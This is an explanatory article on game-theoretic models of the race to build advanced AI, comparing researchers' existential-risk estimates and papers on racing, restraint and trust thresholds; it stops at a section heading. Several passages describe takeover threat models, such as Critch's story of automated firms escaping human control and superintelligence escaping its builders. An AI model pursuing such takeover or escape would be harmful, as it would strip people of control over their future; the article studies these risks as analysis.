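# Choosing Models of Coordination and Setting Historical Priors on Existential Risk from AI

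## How two researchers can share a model and disagree about the risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Estimates of its probability vary enormously, even among experts. Much of the argument is about whether anyone can make very capable machines do what people want, and the rest is about how people will behave. Safety work takes time and money, so a company or government that commits to it (that *restrains*) may lose ground to one that goes ahead as fast as possible (that *races*). Researchers reason about this choice with coordination models, which are simplified descriptions of who acts, what they can choose and what they gain. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Many researchers then turn to history, both to decide which model fits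 AI and to set a starting probability for catastrophe.

In an April 2020 podcast, the host, Lucas Perry, asked two AI safety researchers for their probability of existential risk from AI. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 5%. Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered 50%. The Future of Life Institute's transcript, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, shows a good deal of agreement between them despite this tenfold gap. Shlegeris remarked that they mostly agreed on the size of the coordination problem, meaning how much people would have to give up to do things the safer way, but that Shah was a lot more optimistic that people would give it up. Shah added that he was also optimistic about incentives, because he thought people already had self-interested reasons to choose the safer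 way. Shlegeris agreed that they differed about incentives too.

Shlegeris and Shah both pictured a crowded, competitive industry. Shlegeris imagined companies that release a more powerful system every year. If one held back its new system, the next three would each move up a place in profits. Researchers who insisted on aligned products (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its users want) would have worse products to sell, and customers could not tell which products were aligned. Shah imagined a hundred or more companies with ten or twenty front runners, but he expected a series of "warning shots", early failures that alarm people without killing them. His example was an AI cashier that gives away free meals because it is optimising for tips. He expected engineers and regulators to respond to such failures. Shlegeris replied that a country without the regulations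 would then have a massive advantage over a country with them.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Shlegeris divided the disagreement into the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the quality of human coordination. The question about speed was whether capabilities would leap suddenly or improve at a steadily increasing rate. The field calls the second possibility a gradual takeoff. Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work both men admired, defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Shah thought a gradual takeoff was 95% likely if human-level AI arrived within a couple of decades, and somewhat less likely if it took longer. Shlegeris said 70%, but warned that he might change his mind after another hour's thought.

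Shlegeris was almost sure that alignment was a real problem that needed solving, while Shah gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first thing anyone tried would just work. Shlegeris also gave a 30% chance of having good "competitive" alignment techniques in time, meaning techniques that add so little burden that anyone would use them. Shah, though the more optimistic of the two, thought that figure was a bit high.

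That leaves coordination, and Shlegeris came to the same view during the conversation. He said takeoff speed was not much of a crux for him, because without competitive techniques he expected disaster even under a gradual takeoff. The main disagreement was perhaps over how well people would coordinate, or how strongly their own incentives would favour alignment.

A rough calculation supports him. If both men accept the 30% chance of cheap, effective alignment, and the worlds where it arrives are treated as safe, all the risk is in the other 70% of cases. Shlegeris's 50% then implies a risk of about 71% in those cases (0.50 ÷ 0.70), and Shah's 5% implies about 7% (0.05 ÷ 0.70). Neither man did this calculation, and Shah's figure assumed a gradual takeoff, so the result is only indicative. Still, nearly all of the gap between them remains when they agree on the technical odds, and it concerns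 what people will do if safety turns out to be expensive.

They also relied on history most when discussing coordination. Shah mentioned cars, aircraft and biosecurity as dangers that the world had handled tolerably, Shlegeris countered with American nuclear threats, and Shah answered that nuclear war "just never happened". History played a smaller part in their discussion of how fast AI would improve. AI Impacts, a research group, had catalogued technologies that improved without sudden jumps, and Shlegeris considered the catalogue strong evidence against his own suspicion that AI might jump. Neither man used history to estimate how hard alignment would be. They looked instead to experiments, such as whether researchers could stop tiny alterations to an image from fooling an image classifier. Shlegeris said that ten years of failure there would make him very pessimistic about the harder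 versions of the problem.

### What follows from a model, and whether it fits

A coordination model is a set of assumptions from which conclusions follow by logic. For example, if every company gains by racing, whatever the others do, then every company that pursues its own gain will race. No observation of the AI industry could refute that inference, because it isn't a claim about the industry. But the assumption that AI companies do gain by racing, whatever the others do, is a claim about the world and may be false.

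Two people can therefore agree on everything that follows from a model and still disagree widely about the risk. To continue the earlier calculation with invented numbers, suppose Shlegeris and Shah both accept that, where alignment is expensive, a race ends in catastrophe 90% of the time and restrained development 2% of the time. To arrive at 71%, Shlegeris must then think a race is about 79% likely in those worlds, while Shah must think it only about 6% likely to arrive at 7%. They differ only on whether the racing model describes the companies and governments in question.

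A model of this kind starts from incentives, so Shah's remark about them is relevant. He supported the remark in a later written comment, arguing that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world and that customers will pay for assistants that do what they ask, which makes some alignment work profitable long before AI becomes dangerous. If he is right, the logic of the race is still valid but applies to fewer situations.

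The part they shared was also looser than it sounds. Perry suggested that Shlegeris was describing a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's self-interest ruins a resource they all need. Shlegeris said that was not quite what he meant. He was thinking of faults that are never anybody's most urgent problem, so nobody fixes them, and by the time they matter everyone depends on the faulty systems. This can happen without any rival gaining an advantage. The phrase "coordination problem" covered both this drift and the competition for profits that he described elsewhere in the conversation, but the two would call for different models.

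### What the percentages count

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. A permanent global tyranny would qualify, and so would a future in which humanity survived but lost all influence over events to AI systems. Estimates of the risk of extinction alone should therefore be lower than estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, and people often don't say which they mean.

Shah's own estimate is an example of how easily this goes wrong. Before the podcast he had spoken to AI Impacts, and Asya Bergal, who published the group's summary, reported his view as a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. A reader complained that people were describing the 90% in several ways, one about things going well in general and another about human extinction specifically. According to a note quoted in the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the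 interview covered only AI systems that pursue goals other than humanity's, which excludes deliberate misuse of AI and AI that makes a nuclear war more likely. The same reader then asked about outcomes in which humans survive but their values become corrupted or frozen. Shah replied that his answer could be above 90% or close to zero, depending on what one meant by people's "actual" values.

The remaining 10% risk also assumed no help from longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future and who do much of the work on AI risk. Shah halved it to 5% to account for their help. In the same comments he added about four percentage points to allow for a sudden takeoff, about which he was pessimistic. That brought his estimate to about 9%, which makes Shlegeris's between five and six times as high, rather than ten times as high as on the podcast. Shah called the 5% figure "very made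 up", and said that on another day he might have put the original 90% at 80% or 95%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a similar caution, that people who give such numbers are offering a gut feeling.

These views date from 2020. Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and 80,000 Hours published, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but said that no argument had persuaded him to expect it by default. Though optimistic about coordination, he argued that a company that wants to get out of a published safety commitment will find a way, and said he would rather have outside auditors and standards that bind the whole industry. He thought the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause was disagreement about whether AI would take over, and that good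 scientific evidence, pointing either way, would do the most to resolve it.

In 2026, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His 2020 estimate of 50% had no deadline, so we can't tell from the two figures whether he has become more or less worried. He also said he mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying 35% by a quarter gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction following a takeover in that decade, so reading the 35% as a forecast of extinction would overstate that risk by a factor of four.

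### How evidence should change an estimate

If people are to settle any of this with evidence, historical or otherwise, they need a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move them. The standard one is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest with probabilities written as odds, the chance for a claim against the chance against it:

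odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Shah puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and Shlegeris puts it at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If a leading company released a system it knew to be unsafe, and both men judged this three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, Shah's odds would rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%, and Shlegeris's to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both men's odds would triple, so Shlegeris's would still be nineteen times Shah's.

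That holds for any evidence whose likelihood ratio they agree on. Enough of it would push both of their estimates close to 0% or both close to 100%, but a single historical episode will not make them agree. A historical case can narrow the gap in odds only if one of them had overlooked it, or if arguing about it changes someone's mind about how strong the evidence is.

Today's AI systems mostly do as they are told, which is about what one would expect whether or not alignment fails later. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is therefore close to 1, and it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Many optimists take comfort from it, but Shah does not. In the 80,000 Hours interview he pointed out that his worries concern systems whose reasoning humans can no longer follow, and current ones are not yet like that.

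Shah made a related argument about nuclear weapons in the comments on Bergal's post. He wrote that states raced to build the bomb because a country could use it on an enemy without destroying itself. A misaligned AI would destroy everyone, including whoever deployed it, so he saw no such motive to race and thought the nuclear race was almost no evidence that an AI race would follow. He compared predicting an AI race from the nuclear one to predicting rain because it rained yesterday, when yesterday was cloudy and today is clear. The commenter he was debating accepted this for the initial race, but suggested that if an AI race did begin, the later nuclear stand-off might still be a guide to how it would go, and Shah agreed.

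The argument depends on developers knowing that they are endangering themselves. The companies Shlegeris describes, which release a slightly better product each year, might never realize this. Even developers who did know might care too little, as the same commenter pointed out, because most of the harm would fall on other countries and on future generations. Shah granted that companies and governments would give the danger far less attention than it deserves. He wrote that the risk ought to be well below 1% from an altruistic point of view, and his own estimate of 10% was already far above that.

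## What each model of coordination predicts

In the simplest coordination models, two parties each choose whether to restrain or race. A party's payoff is called T (the temptation) if it races alone, R (the reward) if both restrain, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it restrains alone. How the parties rank these payoffs determines the game's equilibria, which are the pairs of choices where neither party would gain by changing only its own choice.

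Researchers seldom dispute the equilibria in this table, because those equilibria follow from the rankings. The table leaves out equilibria in which the parties choose at random.

| Game | Ranking | Equilibria | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race | Enforcement |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both race | Assurance |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other restrains | Commitment |
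| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race | None |

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to delay a release for a year of safety tests, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival delays, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by delaying. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by delaying. So both companies race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they delayed. Trust would not change this, because a company that was certain its rival would delay would still do better by racing. A fine larger than 1 for skipping the tests would make delaying the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to testify against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand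 Corporation in 1950.

If the companies preferred a joint delay to any other outcome, perhaps because they feared what an untested system might do, they would be in a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. A company in a stag hunt races only because it expects its rival to race, so inspections that show it what the rival is doing may be enough to prevent a race.

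In chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other and dare each other to swerve, a joint race is the worst outcome for both companies. Each wants to race if the other will back down, so each tries to convince the other that it never will. If both commit to racing, they get that worst outcome. Committing to match whatever the rival does is safer. A rival that believes this commitment can't expect to race alone, so it has to choose between both companies holding back (R) and both racing (P). It will prefer R, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

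Deadlock has no such remedy because both parties would rather race together than restrain together. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) gave the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both preferred an arms race to arms control. He thought the word "cooperation" had no meaning there, and he advised analysts to consider deadlock before asking why the parties in a conflict failed to realise a common interest. However, deadlock describes only the parties' own preferences. Two companies in deadlock might be endangering everyone else, who would then have good reason to change the companies' payoffs.

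The same people with the same wishes can face different games. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009) imagined two men in a rowboat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, each will row whatever the other does, and they have no coordination problem. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt.

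### How much trust a stag hunt requires

A stag hunt has two equilibria, so the ranking alone does not settle what a party should do. That depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain. Call this probability p. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A party loses P − S if it restrains while the other races, and R − T if it races while the other restrains. The larger P − S is, the more a party needs to trust the other before restraining.

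In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), a hare is worth 3 to a hunter whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer is worth 4, and a hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing. (T and P are equal here, which doesn't affect the argument.) The threshold is 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 75%. A hunter with no idea what the other will do might assume a 50% chance that the other will hunt the deer. He then expects 2 from the deer and 3 from the hare, so he chases the hare, although he knows that both would be better off hunting the deer together.

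When the threshold is above one half, game theorists call the worse equilibrium "risk-dominant", which here means that T + P is greater than R + S. Skyrms described a large population whose members meet at random, adopt whichever strategy has been doing best and occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Deer hunting does better if people can choose their partners. In his model with Robin Pemantle, deer hunters learn to seek one another out, and if they do this faster than people change their strategies, the hare hunters gradually copy them.

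Larger groups need far more trust to coordinate. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand can hardly do so. Suppose one company racing is enough to ruin restraint for all the others, the payoffs are those of the deer and the hare, and the companies decide independently. Among ten companies, each must be about 97% likely to restrain before restraint makes sense for any of them. Among a hundred, the number Shah pictured in the industry, the figure rises to 99.7%. Companies that watch and respond to one another would not need to be so reliable, because their choices would not be independent.

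### What repetition changes

All of this assumes that the parties meet only once. Skyrms also worked out what happens when they may meet again, using the same payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 1) as in the example of the two AI companies above. After each round there is a 60% chance of another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Each party either races in every round or follows a "trigger" strategy, holding back until the other party races and then racing in every later round.

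Two trigger players restrain throughout and collect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. Someone who races against a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 7, while the trigger player gets 1 and then 2 a round, for a total of 4. Two constant racers get 5 each. The ranking is now R > T > P > S, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt with a trust threshold of two thirds.

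With these payoffs the threshold simplifies to (1 − d) ÷ d, where d is the chance of another round. When d is 90%, the threshold is 11%. When d is 50%, it reaches 100%, so no amount of trust is enough, and for any lower d the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition helps only if the parties think another round is likely enough. If somebody can win a race outright, the losers may have no later round in which to retaliate.

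According to the essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an apparent prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt through repeated meetings, reputations, enforceable contracts or insight into how the other party thinks. Repetition is common, but a repeated game usually has many equilibria that improve on a permanent race, and they favour different parties. The essay compares this to two friends who want to spend the evening together but like different pubs. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems, in which people gain by settling on the same option but have to work out which one.

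The mathematics behind this is the folk theorem, which holds that threats can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour in a repeated game, provided that everyone does better than they could on their own. Suppose two companies each get 2 a round if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. One company could restrain only two times in three and threaten to race for ever unless its rival restrains every time. It would average 2⅓ a round and the rival 1⅓. The rival would accept this because a permanent race would give it only 1. But the rival could make the same demand in reverse, and if neither gave way they would race for ever, though both wanted a deal.

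A long future can thus make a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. Parties that expect an agreement to last have more reason to hold out for better terms. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument formally in 1998, according to study notes headed *Oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*.

There is little evidence on how many real prisoner's dilemmas are like this. One reader tested the essay on five examples from Wikipedia's article about the prisoner's dilemma and decided that four were really disputes over which equilibrium to pick: climate negotiations, personal relationships, the Cold War arms race and doping in sport. Doping qualified only because sports bodies have to negotiate about who will police it. The fifth example, advertising, did not qualify because rival companies face limits on what they may discuss with each other. Five examples judged by one person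 are not enough to establish what is true of most real prisoner's dilemmas.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

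A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, and when µ is 2, going from the lowest possible skill to the highest adds 2.

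Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and with enmity e, a win taken from a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the probability of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 60%. It falls to 20% at e = 0.5 and to zero at e = 0.4.

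With enough enmity between them, teams in the model cut their precautions even though they know a disaster would be worth nothing to them. Shah's argument that nobody has a motive to race towards a technology that would destroy its owner holds in the model when the teams don't much mind losing, or when skill matters so much that cutting precautions gains them little.

If each team knows its own skill but nobody else's, the more skilled ones take more care, and disasters happen mainly when even the winner is weak. If every team knows every skill level, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, its safety level is 0.3, because with any more the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with e = 1 throughout, gives these probabilities of disaster:

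| | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Five teams, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous. Under its formulas, complete ignorance is always the safest condition. In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues also claim that the danger grows the more the teams know, but they explain later in the paper that this isn't always so. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 50% under ignorance, 78% if each team knows only its own skill, and 67% if each team knows every team's skill. In this example, teams that know only their own skill would make the race safer by telling one another what they know.

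Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own skill and µ is 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Below a µ of about 7, five teams are more dangerous than two. When no team knows any skill level, the risk at µ = 10 is zero for both two teams and five, although the paper describes it as strictly increasing with the number of teams.

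These results assume that teams choose once and know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. The teams can't punish one another later, which rules out the trigger strategies that turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### When competition selects the outcome

In the models so far, the parties understand their situation and choose accordingly. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) described how humanity could lose control of its future without anyone choosing that outcome. In his main story, companies adopt software that does much of a manager's work, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they need no human workers and nobody can tell what they are aiming at. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators struggle to show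 that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production eventually uses up the land, water and air that humans need.

Critch then retold the story twice, first with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The ending was the same each time. He concluded that the cause was competitive pressure to produce, which rewards whoever automates fastest, so it doesn't matter which company takes which step. He counted AI companies' race to the bottom on safety standards as another example.

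In this story, even if a manager very much wants to keep people in charge, her company will shrink while a less careful one grows. Persuading her changes which companies survive but not the direction of the economy. Critch therefore wanted measures to reduce competitive pressure, alongside work on making individual AI systems care about human survival. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

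*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of selection mathematically. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better. In one example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is large and close, a developer's other earnings hardly matter, so the payoffs are easy to approximate. Two safe developers share the prize, and each one's share per unit of time can count as 1. Two unsafe developers get 1.5 × (1 − r) each. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe developer takes the whole prize and gets 3 × (1 − r), while the safe one gets nothing.

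With these payoffs, three of the four games appear as the risk of a setback rises. Below 33% the developers are in deadlock, since both do better if both are unsafe. From 33% to 67% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 67% they are in a stag hunt. Han and colleagues found that unsafe development takes over at every level of risk up to 78%, although from 33% upwards the developers would do better if all were safe. Between 67% and 78%, joint safety is an equilibrium, but the population still moves away from it because the trust threshold does not fall below one half until the risk passes 78%.

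In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk, but the results were much the same when all developers shared the damage. Adding developers had a larger effect, widening the range of risks at which unsafe development wins until no safe range remained. This happened because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who ignores the precautions and finishes first.

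## Why the same AI race is described as different games

In Han and colleagues' model, raising only the risk of a setback changed the game. Anyone who models the real race to build advanced AI must estimate such numbers, usually with very little evidence, and two people whose estimates differ slightly can describe different games.

### One race with four sets of odds

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two countries each choose whether to restrain or race. Winning is worth V = 10, losing costs D = 6, and a catastrophe costs each country L = 100, whoever caused it. If both restrain, each gets R = 3. The probability of catastrophe is q if one country races and r if both do. Unless there is a catastrophe, a country that races alone is certain to win, and two racing countries have equal chances. The other payoffs are then

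T = (1 − q)V − qL

S = −(1 − q)D − qL

P = (1 − r)(V − D)/2 − rL

Changing only q and r produces four different games:

| q | r | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 7.8 | 3 | −2.1 | −7.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7% | 10% | 2.3 | 3 | −8.2 | −12.6 | Stag hunt |
| 4% | 20% | 5.6 | 3 | −18.4 | −9.8 | Chicken |
| 10% | 20% | −1.0 | 3 | −18.4 | −15.4 | Restraint is always best |

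Game theorists call the game in the last row harmony. A country there does better to restrain even if its rival races.

With these payoffs, a country gains by racing when its rival holds back, as long as q is below about 6.4%. Whether it gains by joining a rival that is already racing depends mainly on how much danger a second racer adds. It gains unless r is at least seven or eight percentage points higher than q.

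Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. If an expert raised her estimates from 5% and 8% to 8% and 11%, her view of the danger would hardly change, but the game that describes the race would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

Calling the game a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma also makes the difference sound larger than it is, because a country in a stag hunt will still race unless it is confident enough that the other will restrain. At 7% and 10%, a country that races alone gets only 0.7 less than it would from joint restraint, while one that restrains alone gets 4.4 less than it would by joining the race. Each side therefore needs to be about 86% confident that the other will restrain before it does so itself. The required confidence is about 70% at 8% and 11%, and 100% at the point where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

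### When a second racer adds no danger

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a race between two countries such as the United States and China. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, one country is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk.

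The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, this gain is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 25, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoffs of a stag hunt. The trust threshold is the gain divided by c, so each country needs to be 80% confident in the other. If c is 100, the threshold falls to 20%.

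Although the title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, the model also allows the stag hunt. It leaves out chicken because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country that joins in adds no danger and regains an even chance of being first. Setting r equal to q in the illustration also leaves only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that a different assumption would change the game. For example, the prisoner's dilemma above would become chicken if a second accelerating country raised the cost from 10 to 40. Which assumption is right depends partly on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the first very capable system, whoever builds it, a second project adds danger mainly by making the first one hurry. If every project might lose control of its own system, two projects could be about twice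 as dangerous as one.

The model also assumes that leading is worth more than following. Abraham and colleagues noted that a country might instead benefit from copying the leader's work. If B were larger than A, neither country would have any reason to accelerate, whatever the other did.

In a longer version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, the countries earn something each round from ordinary progress in AI. With c at 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 10 overall when AGI arrives. If each country keeps to one pace throughout and AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, a country would have to earn only about 1.1 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating alone to cancel that gain. If the chance is one in two, it would have to earn 10 more. Countries that think AGI is close therefore have less reason to keep to the baseline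 pace.

### How bad a catastrophe is compared with losing

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to commentators such as Hunter Ash, who had argued that an agreement to stop building advanced AI could not hold unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). If either does, the winner takes a certain amount from the loser, unless the winner's AI escapes control, which dooms everyone.

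Racing alone is worse than a joint pause when the probability of doom is greater than

W / (W + M)

where W is the value of winning and M is how bad doom would be. Ash's 50% is correct if doom is only as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the boundary falls to 10%. The essay cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk as having put the probability at 10% or more, and concludes that agreement is possible in principle by the company leaders' own lights.

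A stag hunt might still require a great deal of trust. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be certain that the other will pause when the probability of doom is 10%, 63% confident when it is 15%, and 44% confident when it is 20%. The essay is right that Ash's fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on how racing alone compares with a joint pause, and neither involves losing to the other side. But the fear does raise the amount of trust required. If the penalty for losing were 20 instead of 6 in the illustration's stag hunt, the game would be the same type, but the confidence required would rise from 86% to 94%.

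One reader questioned the nine-to-one ratio, arguing that a leader might expect a well-behaved superintelligence to save him from ageing and death, which would make building it quickly worth far more to him personally. The author replied that government decision-makers mostly don't think about life extension, though company leaders might.

The model also treats AI as a way of taking things from other people. If AI creates wealth as well, the gain from winning may exceed the loss from losing. According to a footnote to the essay, the game then becomes a deadlock if the risk is low enough, meaning that both sides would rather race than forgo the benefits. Abraham and colleagues avoided this by assuming that AGI arrives even at the baseline pace, so the countries in their model never have to give it up. Someone who favours careful development and someone who favours a complete halt could both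 call their choice "restraint" and disagree about the game only because they mean different things by the word.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also concluded that the race is a stag hunt, which they called a trust dilemma. They started from two assumptions that they attributed to people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

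They argued that if these assumptions are true, even a country winning the race is in serious danger. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. And the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint, so a state will race only if it expects its rival to race.

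The argument applies only if AI improves suddenly. Katzke and Futerman accepted that if progress were gradual, other states could probably keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Shah expected a gradual takeoff, and so could accept every step of their argument without expecting it to describe the real race.

Their own figures leave the amount of trust a state needs very uncertain. In one example, the United States believes that its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. The United States regards being at China's mercy as no better than extinction, so it builds. On these figures it would restrain only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman illustrated the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, and these require only 11% confidence.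 (This takes 2 as the payoff for racing alone, as their explanation implies, though their printed table gives it to the side that restrains.)

They thought that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement, because joint restraint is so much better than a race. But even when a race would be much worse, each side may need high confidence that the other will hold back. In the illustration's stag hunt, joint restraint is worth 11.2 more than a joint race, yet each side needs to be 86% confident because it would lose so little by racing while the other held back.

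### Sabotage and the chance to respond

In the models so far, players could compete only by going faster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, modelled the United States and China as players who can also sabotage each other. In its one-off game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries commit sabotage. Root called this a prisoner's dilemma too, although a verified promise not to accelerate would be of little use to a country whose rival can still attack its data centres.

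In Root's game both countries carry out sabotage, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected the threat of it to keep the peace. They described a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that tries to dominate AI on its own can expect rivals to disable its project, so none should try. A RAND researcher objected in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

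Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each made the rivalry worse. His result for repeated play is the opposite of what happened with the trigger strategies in Skyrms's example. Root found, however, that conditions for cooperation could appear once he included existential risks that build up over time. Like Abraham and colleagues, he found these conditions only when the shared danger was large enough.

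*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies instead of countries. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in September 2026, after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. From then on, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

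They compared two possible equilibria, racing and pacing. When that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, and when it is intermediate, both are. When it is high, only pacing is, because a firm in the lead does better to stop and wait even if the firm behind it is still racing.

Suppose two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both go at full speed, and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant once they are ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5%, the extra growth outweighs it and both firms prefer to race, which makes the game a Deadlock. If it is above 5%, both prefer to keep pace with safety research.

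Pacing can hold without outside enforcement because the firms watch each other, so a firm that breaks away gains only a short lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can keep new capabilities secret until they release a product, because the firm that breaks away can then build a larger lead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but when the risk rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety research, racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms do.

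### A race game played for money

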